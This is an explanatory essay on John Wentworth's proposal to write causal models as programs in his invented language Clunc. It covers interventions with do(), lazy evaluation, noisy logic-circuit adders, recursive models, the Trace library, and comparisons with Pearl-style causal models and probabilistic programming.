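# John Wentworth's "Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs"

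## Causal models written as programs

A causal model is a mathematical description of which things in a system affect which others, and how. People usually draw one as a diagram, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher John Wentworth proposed writing the model the way programmers write code, in small named pieces that can use one another. Each piece needs only one definition, however often it occurs in the system, so a few lines of text can define a diagram far too large to draw.

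Repetition makes ordinary causal diagrams unwieldy. *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks* (Koller and Pfeffer, 2013), first presented in 1997, compares building a large network of variables and arrows by hand to "programming using logical circuits". A modeller can reuse a fragment only by copying it, and must then repeat any later correction in every copy. Wentworth's main example is an actual logic circuit, an adder with several hundred identical gates.

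### Structural equations and do()

The diagram behind such a model is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG: every arrow has a direction, and no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. In a causal DAG each variable depends on its parents and on chance, and the rule that computes it is its structural equation:

```
X = f(parents of X, U)
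```

Here U is a noise term that represents every cause of X the model leaves out. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the probability of a complete set of values is the product, over all variables, of the probability of each one's value given its parents' values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates such equations with a gas grill. Its equations include Flame = Gas level × Igniter and Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on. Suppose the gas is on high and somebody forces the flame to low by other means. To represent this intervention, the modeller replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays high. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(Flame = 1).

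Setting a value in this way differs from conditioning on it, which means looking only at the cases where the variable took that value. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days, both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines, but seeing Cheryl eat one is evidence of the deficiency, so the estimated chance of a migraine rises to 0.17/0.26, or about 0.65. Making her eat a banana gives no information about her potassium, because the intervention cuts the arrow from deficiency to banana. The chance of a migraine therefore stays at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

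Pearl writes the second probability as P(migraine | do(banana = 1)), which makes do() look like one more piece of evidence. Wentworth's earlier *Logical Representation of Causal Models* (2020) avoids this by having do() take a whole model M and return a new model, in which the chosen variable has no incoming arrows and its rule is a constant. A programming language can include an operator like this. The notation for each probability then includes its model, so P(migraine | M, banana = 1) is 0.65 and P(migraine | do(M, banana = 1)) is 0.26.

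### Clunc

Wentworth made up a language for the purpose and named it Clunc. Its only building block is the clunc, a set of named definitions that does the work of both a function (code that takes inputs and returns an output) and a class (a template from which a program makes many similar objects). The first example is a small piece of arithmetic:

```
quad = Clunc {
    x = 4                      # a default value
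    constant = 3               # another default
    linear = 2*x + constant    # 8 + 3 = 11
    result = x*x + linear      # 16 + 11 = 27
}
```

Asking for quad.result gives 27. The do() operator makes a copy of quad with some of the definitions replaced, and the rest of the copy follows from the replacement:

| Variable | quad | do(quad, x=2) | do(quad, linear=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 2 | 4 |
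| constant | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| linear | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| result | 27 | 11 | 16 |

The last column behaves like the grill. Overriding linear changes result, which depends on it, and leaves x at 4.

A clunc has no fixed inputs or outputs. In quad, x looks like an input and result like an output, but a user can override or read any variable. Each variable is defined once and can't be overwritten, so making a copy never changes the original. Definitions can also be random, such as x = random.normal(0, 1), which draws x from a bell curve. Every copy that do() makes is a separate instance with its own random draws, so do(M) is useful even with no changes listed, because each use gives another independent sample from M.

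Clunc is also lazy, meaning that it computes a value only when it is needed. Besides saving work, this lets a change to one variable affect the variables that depend on it. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* with a program that sets x to 0, sets y equal to x, and then computes y under do(x → 1). The answer should be 1. A language that computes every value immediately has already stored y as the number 0, so changing x afterwards has no effect on y. A lazy language has stored the rule "y equals x", together with what it needs to apply the rule later, so the change reaches y. Likewise, for do(quad, x=2) to give the right answer, linear in quad has to be a rule involving x, not the number 11.

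With these rules in place, one operator can do three jobs that usually have separate names. Calling a function means fixing some of its variables and reading off another, as in do(quad, x=2).result. Making a subclass means keeping all the definitions of an existing class except the few that the programmer rewrites. Koller and Pfeffer describe subclasses of probabilistic models similarly, as redefining some functions and perhaps adding others. Intervening on a causal model means keeping all of its structural equations except those of the chosen variables. In each case the programmer copies a set of rules, replaces some and lets the consequences follow, though for a different reason.

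A clunc containing random variables is therefore an ordinary causal DAG, and each line of the clunc is a structural equation. Wentworth adds only that a line may call another model or a new instance of its own model, as in the post's factorial example.

### From a gate to a 32-bit adder

The circuit is built from NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Wentworth assumes that somebody else has already written a model of the gate, and that this model uses actual voltages, including noise. Four NAND gates make an XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The comments below show the noiseless values for inputs 1 and 0.

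```
XOR = Model {
    a = 0                                             # the caller sets 1
    b = 0                                             # the caller leaves 0
    intermediate = do(NAND, a=a, b=b).result          # gives 1
    left = do(NAND, a=a, b=intermediate).result       # gives 0
    right = do(NAND, a=intermediate, b=b).result      # gives 1
    result = do(NAND, a=left, b=right).result         # gives 1
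}
```

In do(NAND, a=a, b=b), the a before the equals sign belongs to the gate and the a after it belongs to the XOR. The text reads like a program that computes XOR, but it is also a probabilistic model, and its joint distribution has one factor for each line. With i, l, r and o for the values of the four gates:

```
P(a, b, i, l, r, o | XOR) =
      I(a = 0)
    × I(b = 0)
    × P(result = i | do(NAND, a=a, b=b))
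    × P(result = l | do(NAND, a=a, b=i))
    × P(result = r | do(NAND, a=i, b=b))
    × P(result = o | do(NAND, a=l, b=r))
```

The indicator I(...) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. (For continuous quantities such as voltages, a density concentrated on a single point must replace the indicator.) Calling do(XOR, a=1, b=0) changes the first factor to I(a = 1) and leaves the other five unchanged.

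The calculation is easier to follow with bits than with voltages. Suppose, as a simplification that Wentworth's post does not make, that each gate gives the correct bit with probability 0.99, whatever its inputs. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) recounts how the mathematician John von Neumann used gates of this kind to study how unreliable parts can make a reliable computer. For inputs a = 1 and b = 0, the XOR outputs 1 if no gate errs, which has probability 0.99⁴, or 0.9606. It also outputs 1 if only the right gate errs, because left is already 0 and the final NAND then gives 1 whatever right is. This adds 0.0097. Six rarer combinations, in which two or more errors cancel, add about 0.0005, so the total probability of a correct output is 0.971. For inputs of 1 and 1, the probability is slightly lower, about 0.961, because a single error in any of the four gates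 makes the output wrong.

The same circuit shows how observing a value differs from setting it. With inputs 1 and 0, left should be 0. If an engineer measures it and finds 1, two single-error explanations are equally likely: the left gate misfired, or the intermediate gate misfired and the left gate responded correctly. The probability that intermediate is wrong therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.5. If the engineer instead forces left to 1 by adding left=1 to the do(), that probability remains 0.01.

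A full adder handles one column of binary addition. It takes a bit from each number and a carry from the column before, and produces a sum bit and a new carry:

```
FULL_ADDER = Model {
    a = 0                                               # bit of the first number
    b = 0                                               # bit of the second number
    c = 0                                               # carry from the previous column
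    s_ab = do(XOR, a=a, b=b).result                     # 4 gates
    s = do(XOR, a=s_ab, b=c).result                     # 4 gates; the sum bit
    carry_ab = do(NAND, a=a, b=b).result                # 1 gate
    carry_c = do(NAND, a=s_ab, b=c).result              # 1 gate
    carry = do(NAND, a=carry_ab, b=carry_c).result      # 1 gate
}
```

Wentworth's version omits ".result" from the three carry lines, so as written they pass a whole gate model where the next gate needs a voltage. In the post's formulas for the adder, the factor for s_ab should be P(result = s_ab | do(XOR, a=a, b=b)), matching how Wentworth treats the NAND gates inside the XOR, but the post mistakenly conditions the XOR's result on its inputs being a and b. The XOR model fixes both inputs at 0, so an input of 1 is impossible and can't be conditioned on. Neither of these small errors affects the idea, though the second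 illustrates why calling a submodel requires do() rather than conditioning.

Thirty-two full adders in a row add two 32-bit numbers. Engineers call this a ripple-carry adder because the carry passes from each adder to the next.

```
ADDER_32 = Model {
    a = (0, ..., 0)                                        # 32 bits, lowest first
    b = (0, ..., 0)                                        # likewise
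    f_0 = do(FULL_ADDER, a=a_0, b=b_0)                     # c keeps its default, 0
    f_i = do(FULL_ADDER, a=a_i, b=b_i, c=f_(i-1).carry)    # for i from 1 to 31
    result = (f_0, ..., f_31)                              # the adders themselves
}
```

The code here deliberately omits ".result" because each f_i is an entire full adder. The next line uses its carry, and a user reads its sum bit as f_i.s. Evaluation is lazy, so requesting the lowest sum bit runs only the eight gates of two XORs, while requesting the highest one runs the whole chain of carries.

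The three models have 19 definitions: six in the XOR, eight in the full adder and five in the last. They unfold into 32 × 11 = 352 gate instances, each with its own noise. An engineer who wants a more realistic gate rewrites the NAND model once, whereas a diagram drawn out in full would need 352 corrections. Different people can also work on different submodels. Wentworth imagines an electrical engineer publishing a model of a chip, which the designers of its packaging and accessories then import. Programs make the model easier to write and change, but computing the probability of a wrong sum still involves all 352 noisy gates.

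Eleven gates per column is two more than necessary. A common design for the full adder uses nine, because the XOR of a and b already contains a gate that computes NAND(a, b), and the second XOR already contains one that computes NAND(s_ab, c). Wentworth's model builds both of these again for the carry. Clunc can express the cheaper circuit by giving each XOR instance a name and reading its insides:

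```
first  = do(XOR, a=a, b=b)
second = do(XOR, a=first.result, b=c)
s      = second.result
carry  = do(NAND, a=first.intermediate, b=second.intermediate).result
```

The two versions are interchangeable if the gates are perfect, but they are different causal models if the gates are noisy. Calling do() a second time on the same gate makes new random draws, while reading a named instance again returns the value already drawn. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 and the same 1% error rate, the sum bit is wrong about 5.7% of the time and the carry about 3.0% of the time in both versions. But both outputs are wrong together about 0.17% of the time in the 11-gate version and 1.9% in the 9-gate version, where one faulty gate can cause both errors. Testing each output separately would not reveal this difference. A modeller using this style therefore has to decide, at every line, whether it refers to the same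 physical part as an earlier line or to another part of the same type.

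## Recursion, symmetry and the Trace library

The adder is large, but its size is fixed in advance. A model that calls itself has no such limit. Wentworth worked out this idea before inventing Clunc, in a 2019 post on causal diagrams with symmetry. The post's example is the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1. The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by convention. In Clunc it looks like this:

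```
factorial = Clunc {
    n = 4                                           # a default value
    base_result = 1                                 # the answer when n is 0
    recurse_result = do(factorial, n=n-1).result    # the factorial of n - 1
    # if n is 0, use base_result; otherwise multiply
    result = (n == 0) ? base_result : n * recurse_result
}
```

A model can refer to itself without breaking the rule against cycles, because each do() makes a new instance. In the causal DAG, the first instance is a block of four variables. One arrow runs from its n to the n of a second block, and another runs from the second block's result back to the first block's recurse_result. The second block contains the same call, which adds a third block, so the chain of identical blocks is infinite.

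An infinite diagram can still give an answer. Here is the chain for the factorial of 3:

| Block | n | Is n equal to 0? | recurse_result | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | yes | not needed | 1 |
| 5 onwards | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

Lazy evaluation starts from the result of block 1 and evaluates lower blocks only as needed. In block 4 the result is base_result regardless of the blocks below, so the calculation stops there. One reader of the 2019 post objected that a program with an infinite diagram could never finish. Wentworth replied that the output depends on only a finite part of the diagram. Without lazy evaluation, the Clunc version would run forever.

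### Symmetry

Wentworth calls this kind of repetition "symmetry". The same subgraph, with the same variables, arrows and rules, recurs within a larger causal DAG. Each occurrence corresponds to one function call. The values can differ between occurrences, as n does above.

Symmetry also covers systems that change over time. Suppose a cup of coffee is 80 degrees warmer than the room and loses a tenth of the difference every minute, so the difference goes 80, 72, 64.8 and so on. The diagram has one block per minute, and every block uses the same rule. A reader asked whether any simulation that advances in small steps by a fixed equation counts as a causal diagram with symmetry, and Wentworth confirmed that it does.

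The 2019 post goes further and describes the universe as apparently one giant causal DAG with symmetry. Another reader objected that quantum physics does not fit, because measurements on entangled particles violate Bell's inequality, a limit on the correlations that ordinary causal diagrams of separate particles and measurements can produce. Wentworth answered that the diagram's variables could describe the whole wavefunction, the quantum state of the entire system. The reader thought this would reduce the diagram to a chain of successive states with no parts. Wentworth expected the wavefunction to have parts, though not ones that match places or familiar objects. The dispute matters little for circuits and coffee, since the reader agreed that causal diagrams are useful approximations in practice.

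Wentworth wanted a learning method that favoured diagrams with short descriptions, but counted only repeated subgraphs as a way of shortening them. A reader questioned this definition, asking what it excluded. Recursive models are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation a computer program can perform, so they should be able to reproduce any pattern that has a short rule. The reader mentioned Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed table sets each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The diagram is one small block repeated endlessly, yet it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row.

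Wentworth replied with an analogy. The digits 123123123... contain a copy of themselves, since removing the first three leaves the same sequence. The digits 123456789101112... also follow a simple rule but contain no such copy. In the same way, expanding a program into a diagram produces repeated subgraphs and no other infinite pattern. A second reader was unconvinced and suggested that a repeated block could generate the irregular pattern if it had extra variables to track its position.

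That is easy to do for the counting digits:

```
count = Clunc {
    k = 1
    digits = write(k)            # "1" here, "2" in the next block
    rest = do(count, k=k+1)      # the next block
}
```

This diagram is symmetric because every block has the same rules, even though its output never repeats. Wentworth's distinction therefore doesn't restrict what such models can produce. At most, it makes the descriptions of some patterns slightly longer.

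The distinction matters more when the variables are given. Suppose a diagram has a separate variable for each number, no arrows between them, and a different constant as the rule for each. A short program could list all these variables, but no rule occurs twice, so the diagram has no symmetry. The counting model behaves like this diagram when somebody sets the digits in the third block to 7, because the fourth block still gives 4. But the counting model also contains the counters k, and setting the third counter to 7 would change every later number too. Whether a real system has such counters is a factual question, which somebody might settle by opening the system up but could not settle from the digits alone. Wentworth's aim from the start, in the 2019 post, was to open up black boxes, in particular agents that are part of the world they act in.

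### Trace

In February 2020 Wentworth described the goals of Trace, a Python library built to store these diagrams. It was meant for abstraction algorithms, which would take a computation and return a simpler one that could still be used to answer a chosen class of questions. Such an algorithm must be able to handle any program's computation using finite memory. It must be able to look up a variable's parents or intervene on the variable without the programmer saying in advance which variables will matter. It must also handle arrows that depend on values, which any conditional creates. In `factorial`, for example, `result` depends on `recurse_result` only when `n` is not 0.

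A causal DAG is usually stored as a table that gives each variable a unique name, a rule and a list of parents. Unique names are awkward when parts repeat, because 32 full adders contain 32 variables called carry. Trace allows many such tables, called contexts, and different contexts can use the same name for different variables. The full adder in Wentworth's February post accidentally shows why this is needed, since it uses the name C for both the incoming and the outgoing carry. In a single table, that would make the carry depend on itself.

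The second principle is the one that Clunc later made central: a function call is a do()-style intervention, in this case on a context.

Wentworth's *Trace README* (2020), the library's introductory guide, builds everything from three kinds of object. A Symbol, written S, is one instance of a variable, and consists of a name and the context in which to look it up. An Expression, written E, is a Python function together with its inputs. A Context is the table itself. A half adder, which adds two bits without an incoming carry, needs all three:

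```
half_adder = Context({
    'a': 0,                                   # first bit
    'b': 1,                                   # second bit
    'sum':   E(op.xor,  [S('a'), S('b')]),    # 1 if exactly one input is 1
    'carry': E(op.and_, [S('a'), S('b')]),    # 1 if both inputs are 1
})
```

S('a') doesn't specify a context, so Trace uses the enclosing one. The value of S('sum', half_adder) is 1, and the carry is 0. The expression half_adder({'a': 1}) is Trace's notation for do(half_adder, a=1). It makes a copy of half_adder in which a is 1. In that copy, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1.

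Factorial is harder to write, because a context has no automatic way to refer to itself. Wentworth puts it inside a second context, which passes it a pointer. Here is the program, with comments added and the inner context renamed "block":

```
factorial = Context({
    # the part that repeats
    'block': Context({
        # choose between two entries, depending on n
        'result': S(S('n') == 0, {
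            True: 1,
            # n times the result of a copy with n - 1
            False: S('n') * S('result', S('block')({'n': S('n') - 1}))
        })
    # hand the block a pointer to itself
    })({'block': S('block')}),
    # start the first block with the caller's n
    'result': S('result', S('block')({'n': S('n')}))
})
```

The conditional is itself a Symbol. Its name is the outcome of the test n == 0, and its context is a table with one entry for True and one for False. Trace therefore needs no separate mechanism for arrows that depend on values.

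### Stepping backwards

Calling get_value() on S('result', factorial({'n': 3})) runs the program and returns 6. To find where the 6 comes from, a program can instead inspect the Symbol's parts. At each point it can examine the name or the context, or look up the name in the context.

| Step | Object examined | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Symbol for the answer | The name "result", and a context that Trace has not yet computed |
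| 2 | That context | An Expression with two inputs: factorial and the change n = 3 |
| 3 | The value of the Expression | A copy of factorial in which n is 3 |
| 4 | "result" in the copy | Another Symbol, for the result of a block with the same n |
| 5 | "result" in that block | A test that comes out False, and so the product of n and the next block's result |

Repeating the last step leads through the blocks for 2 and 1 to the block for 0, where the test is True and the entry is the number 1. The multiplications in the blocks for 1, 2 and 3 then give 1, 2 and 6.

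Running the code yields one number. Trace also gives the value of every instance of every variable, the expression that produced it and the instances that went into that expression. For example, the 6 is the product of a 3 and a 2, and the 2 came from the block where n was 2. A debugger gives a human programmer similar information one line at a time, but few languages make it available to another program. Wentworth suggests backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as one use for Trace. Backpropagation needs this kind of information because it works backwards through a calculation to find how much each value affected the output.

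All this takes about as much memory as ordinary source code, because Trace stores the block once and copies it only on request. The saving lasts only while most of the trace remains unexamined, since an algorithm that visited every instance would have to create them all.

Wentworth calls Trace "pretty terrible" as a language for people to write in. The README warns that the syntax may change and that users should not expect the library to be pleasant, since the work went into the core ideas and not the engineering. A more serious limitation is that the README's examples are a half adder and a factorial, neither of which involves randomness. Wentworth was already testing abstraction algorithms on Trace in February, but the README presents none, so it shows how the data structure works but not what he built it for.

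Wentworth moved away from the library in later posts. "Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs" uses Clunc's cleaner notation, and a reader reproduced the results of its quad example in a few lines of Nix, an existing lazy language. The Nix version provides the do() operator but not the inspectable trace. In another 2020 post, Wentworth announced that the project was "wrapping up for now" and proposed extending a different library, algex, to attach data to this kind of model.

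### What an intervention reaches

The 2019 post asks what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11, where f is the factorial function. As arithmetic the question makes no sense, since the factorial of 3 can only be 6. As a question about a computation it is an ordinary intervention: somebody reaches into the machine and changes one value on its way from one block to the next. In Clunc:

```
f3 = do(factorial, n=3, result=11)                     # 11
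f4 = do(factorial, n=4, recurse_result=f3.result)      # 4 × 11 = 44
f5 = do(factorial, n=5, recurse_result=f4.result)      # 5 × 44 = 220
```

The answer is 220, which we can check with backpropagation. In the normal calculation f(5) is 120, and each extra unit in f(3) adds 4 × 5 = 20, so raising f(3) from 6 to 11 adds 100.

The three lines could be a single expression with each do() nested inside the next, but the modeller would still have to rebuild every block between the change and the answer, which would be 97 blocks for f(100). A shortcut is to edit the definition so that result is 11 whenever n is 3. This also gives 220, but only because the calculation of f(5) uses f(3) once.

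The Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) show how a counterfactual question about a recursive program can be ambiguous. Each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it, so a recursive program for the fifth number calls itself for the fourth and the third, and the call for the fourth calls for the third again. If the third number were 11 in both calls, the fourth would be 12 and the fifth would be 23. If it were 11 in only one of them, the fifth would be 14. Wentworth describes questions like these as well-defined and unambiguous, but that is true only when the question specifies which call it changes, and "if the third number were 11" doesn't.

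Changing a default value shows the same distinction. Suppose a modeller wants the factorial of 0 to be 5 and writes do(factorial, n=4, base_result=5).result. The answer is still 24. The outermost block now has a base_result of 5, but a block uses base_result only when its n is 0, and here n is 4. The outermost block calls do(factorial, n=3), where factorial refers to the original definition, so base_result is 1 in every block below.

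To reach every block, the modeller can edit the definition itself, or make each call pass the value along:

```
recurse_result = do(factorial, n=n-1, base_result=base_result).result
```

With either change, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 5 = 120. Programmers who think of do() as making a subclass may have expected this answer, because in most object-oriented languages a method that calls itself on the same object keeps using the subclass's overrides. Clunc's factorial instead refers back to the original by name. The Trace program behaves similarly because its pointer leads to the stored block, not the current copy.

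Wentworth ends the February post by saying he might change Trace's notation to suit interventions on the trace rather than on the program. An intervention on the program changes a definition and so affects every instance made from it, while an intervention on the trace changes only one instance, however deep in the calculation. For the adder, the first would represent a design flaw in all 352 gates and the second a single faulty gate. The March README kept the original notation, which lets a program read any instance in the trace. But the modeller can change an instance only by copying a context with new entries and then reconnecting the copy to everything that depends on it.

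## Comparison with Pearl's causal models and probabilistic programming

*Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* calls any clunc with random variables a "typical Pearl-style causal DAG". This is true of the 32-bit adder, which has finitely many variables, each with one rule, so its whole graph could be drawn by expanding every call. Tavares and colleagues describe causal graphs as equivalent to straight-line programs, which run a fixed list of operations without loops or branches. The adder is such a program, written more compactly.

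A recursive clunc isn't typical. Its graph can be infinite, and the values determine which part of the graph matters, as they did for the factorial of 3. Its equations can also fail to determine an answer. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023), which restates Pearl's theory, requires a model's equations to have exactly one solution for every value of the noise and every intervention. The factorial model breaks this rule when n is −1. The calls go on to −2, −3 and so on without reaching 0, so the program runs forever. The equations also have more than one solution. The results 1, −1, 1/2, −1/6 and so on satisfy all of them, and so do the same numbers doubled.

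An infinite graph doesn't always cause this trouble. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) extends structural equations to infinitely many variables by giving each variable a whole-number time, starting from 0, and letting it depend only on variables with earlier times. The cooling coffee fits, with minutes as the times. The factorial doesn't, because the result in block 1 depends on the result in block 2, which depends on block 3, and so on, so the times would have to decrease forever. A modeller could instead use one variable for each number, so that f(3) depends on f(2), f(2) on f(1), and f(1) on f(0). But this merges calls with the same argument, which would be a mistake if each call made its own random draws.

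In *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), Icard treats arbitrary programs as causal models, including programs that may never finish. His example is a race in which a tortoise starts one space ahead of a hare and moves one space per turn. The hare stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps between one and seven spaces, and the program stops when the hare catches up. The hare also averages one space per turn, which is just enough for it to catch up eventually with probability 1. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, the hare might never catch up and the program might never stop. The probabilities of the possible outcomes would then sum to less than 1, which can't happen in a finite causal DAG. Icard argues against excluding such programs because nobody could tell the two races apart in practice.

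Causal arrows are also harder to find in programs. In Icard's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if some change in X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed. A computer searching through all the possible settings will eventually find such a change if one exists, but it may search forever if none does, so the question is only semi-decidable. For example, if a program runs some calculation on X and writes the answer to Y, then X is a direct cause of Y unless the calculation gives the same answer for every X, and no algorithm can decide that for all calculations. Recursion makes Clunc powerful enough to have the same problem, so the text of a clunc doesn't always reveal whether the variables mentioned in a line affect its result.

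A program can represent questions that change the number of variables. Icard imagines an exam at which every student has a pencil. Would another five students have had pencils too? They would if the school supplies one pencil per student, but perhaps not if there just happened to be enough. A program that loops over the students can model the extra students by running the loop five more times. A DAG with a fixed list of students has no variables for the extra five.

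### Bea and Cam

Programs can also break a law that Pearl calls composition: if setting A would make both B and C true, then setting A and B would make C true. In Icard's counterexample, Bea and Cam are neighbours of Alf. Each is willing to help Alf, but not if the other is already helping. When Alf is in trouble, each looks once, sees nobody there, and prepares to go. All variables start at 0:

```
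if A = 1 and C = 0 then D := 1    # Alf is in trouble, no Cam: Bea decides to go
if A = 1 and B = 0 then E := 1    # Alf is in trouble, no Bea: Cam decides to go
B := D                            # Bea goes
C := E                            # Cam goes
```

Setting A to 1 makes both Bea and Cam go. Holding both A and B at 1 from the start keeps Cam at home, because Cam sees Bea helping. Under composition, Cam should still go.

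Clunc's write-once rule blocks this example. B starts at 0 and may change later, which no variable in a clunc can do. Simply turning the four lines into definitions wouldn't work, because D would depend on C, C on E, E on B and B on D, and a request for any of them would never finish. The modeller has to give the earlier and later situations different names:

```
help = Clunc {
    A = 0
    B_before = 0
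    C_before = 0
    B_after = A and not C_before
    C_after = A and not B_before
}
```

In do(help, A=1), both neighbours go. Adding B_after=1 changes nothing, as composition requires. Adding B_before=1 keeps Cam at home, but this doesn't violate composition, since B_before was 0 in do(help, A=1).

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, agree that adding times removes the counterexample, but they think it too strict to require times everywhere. People often leave them out, and often use programs whose workings they can't see. For example, an image generator might include clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, yet leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. This is a good reason to study a weaker logic for black boxes, but it counts less against Clunc, because Wentworth wants models whose workings can be inspected.

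Writing each variable only once does not guarantee composition in every language. Ibeling and Icard's 2019 paper points out that a program may react to an intervention even if the intervention leaves the variable's value unchanged. The paper excludes such programs, requires the ordering by time described above, and proves that the remaining programs support exactly the same counterfactuals as computable structural equations. A rule in a clunc uses only the values of other variables, regardless of whether an intervention set them. Composition therefore holds for every Clunc calculation that finishes, provided that the random draws stay the same, but they usually change under do().

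### This case or a new one

A counterfactual asks what would have happened in this very case. Pearl's method for answering it has three steps, which Icard also applies to programs:

1. Abduction: use the observations to update the probabilities of the chance events.
2. Action: intervene to make the supposition true.
3. Prediction: calculate the outcome in the changed model, with the updated chance events.

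Here is a clunc in which the difference between this case and a new one is large:

```
flip = Clunc {
    x = 0
    u = random.bernoulli(0.1)    # 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0
    y = x XOR u                  # 1 if exactly one of them is 1
}
```

Suppose somebody observes that y is 1. Since x is 0, u must be 1, so if x had been 1 in this case, y would have been 1 XOR 1, which is 0. But do(flip, x=1) draws u again, and y comes out as 1 with probability 0.9. That result correctly describes what usually happens when somebody sets x to 1. Drawing u again therefore suits a model of another gate or another car of the same type, but not a question about what the gate that just misfired would have done.

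The modeller can repair this by passing the noise along:

```
actual = do(flip)
other  = do(flip, x=1, u=actual.u)
```

Whenever actual.y is 1, other.y is 0. Clunc still has no command for abduction, so the modeller would have to either generate many copies of actual and keep the roughly one in ten where y is 1, or work out u by hand.

The repair depends on u having a name in the copied model. In the XOR circuit, the noise is inside the NAND gates. To ask what this circuit would have done with a different input, the modeller must name the noise in the gate model and rewrite the XOR to accept four noise values and pass them to the gates. The 32-bit adder would need 352 noise values, passed down through three layers of models, and a recursive model might need an unlimited number. The supposition can also change which calls take place, leaving some draws from the actual run unused and requiring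 new draws for the new calls.

The race shows how a program can handle the mixture of old and new draws. Suppose the hare jumped one space on the first turn, stayed put on the second and jumped three on the third, catching the tortoise on space 4. If it had not moved on the first turn, but the second and third turns had gone the same way, it would have been on space 3 and still behind. The tortoise would have reached space 5 on the fourth turn, so the hare would have needed a jump of at least two to catch up. The actual race ended before that turn, so its draws are new, and the probability of such a jump is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, or about 0.21. In an entirely new race where the hare fails to move on the first turn, its probability of catching up by the fourth is about 0.38.

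### Probabilistic programming

A reader of Wentworth's post commented that probabilistic programming languages are "centered around this basic idea". Wentworth wrote in 2024 that people who know the field could view this kind of world model as simply a probabilistic program. Such a program makes random choices, and the language treats it as the definition of a probability distribution.

Probabilistic programming languages mainly add a way to learn from observations. The user states the observations, and a general-purpose algorithm calculates or estimates the probabilities of everything else. Clunc can define the noisy XOR but has no command for "given that the left gate reads 1". When another reader asked what use the languages were, the reply was that they let people without specialist training write complicated statistical models without building the methods for evaluating them. Researchers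 have also given many of these languages a formal semantics, an exact account of which distribution each program defines. The post instead explains Clunc through short rules and examples.

The field already had recursive models before 2020. Pfeffer and Koller (2000), in *Semantics and Inference for Recursive Probability Models*, presented a language for them with a formal semantics and an inference algorithm, and mentioned uses in genetics and in modelling language. *Toward General Analysis of Recursive Probability Models* notes that inference is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about every recursive model. An existing algorithm added to Clunc to support conditioning therefore could not be expected to work in every case.

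Reusable submodels predate Clunc. The object-oriented Bayesian networks that Koller and Pfeffer presented in 1997 have classes, instances and subclasses, and each network is equivalent to a functional program with random choices. The biggest difference is that a clunc doesn't separate interface nodes from internal ones. *A comparison of graphical methods in the case of the murder of Meredith Kercher* (2024) explains that a class in an object-oriented network can have internal nodes as well as input and output nodes, which connect it to the larger network.

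Koller and Pfeffer report that hidden internals and repeated classes can both speed up inference. For example, the 11-gate full adder has three input bits and two output bits, so a table of 8 × 4 = 32 probabilities fully describes its effect on the rest of the circuit. An algorithm can compute the table once and reuse it for all 32 columns. This fails if another part of the model uses the value of an internal gate, as the 9-gate adder does with its XORs. Clunc allows such access everywhere, so an algorithm would have to check for it first.

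Laskey and Mahoney's "network fragments" are a looser form of reuse. *SPOOK* (2013), which describes another object-oriented system, compares them to macros, pieces of text that a computer inserts into a program before running it. Fragments assume less about one another, so they can fit together in more ways. A reader of Wentworth's post noticed that his adder looked much like one written in Verilog, a language in which engineers describe circuits as modules and connections. Wentworth agreed that hardware description languages solve a similar problem in similar ways.

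### Languages with a do() operator

Ordinary probabilistic programming languages have no built-in counterfactuals, although programmers can construct them by hand. *MultiVerse* (2019) argues that existing methods require changing the model and keeping several versions of it. The usual construction, which Pearl calls a twin network, gives two copies of the model the same chance events. The programmer enters the observations in one copy and intervenes in the other.

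One reader thought Clunc's do() was just assignment, which gives a variable a new value. Wentworth replied that it was closer to creating a subclass on the fly. James Koppel, one of Tavares's co-authors, agreed that it wasn't assignment and called it "lazy dynamic scope". In most languages, a name inside a function refers to the variable visible where the function is defined. Under dynamic scope, it refers to whatever value the function's caller has set. Laziness, which Clunc also has, lets that value reach the rules that depend on it. *Dynamic Scope + Laziness = Counterfactuals* (Koppel, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2021) describes both features as previously thought useless.

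Koppel's term fits OmegaC, the language of Tavares and colleagues, better than it fits Clunc. If a factorial program in OmegaC takes its base value from a variable outside the function, an intervention on that variable applies to every recursive call, whereas overriding base_result in Clunc's factorial applies only to the outermost block.

Tavares and colleagues also prove that a programmer can't add do() to their language just by replacing each use of it with other code and leaving the rest of the program unchanged. They give two expressions that behave identically in every program without do() but produce different results, 1 and 0, in a program with it. The short Nix version of Clunc doesn't conflict with this proof, because the reader who wrote it put every rule in a special form from the start, with 2 * self.x in place of 2 * x, where "self" stands for the finished copy with all its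 changes. The reader stopped before the causal examples because Nix lacks basic numerical functions such as square roots.

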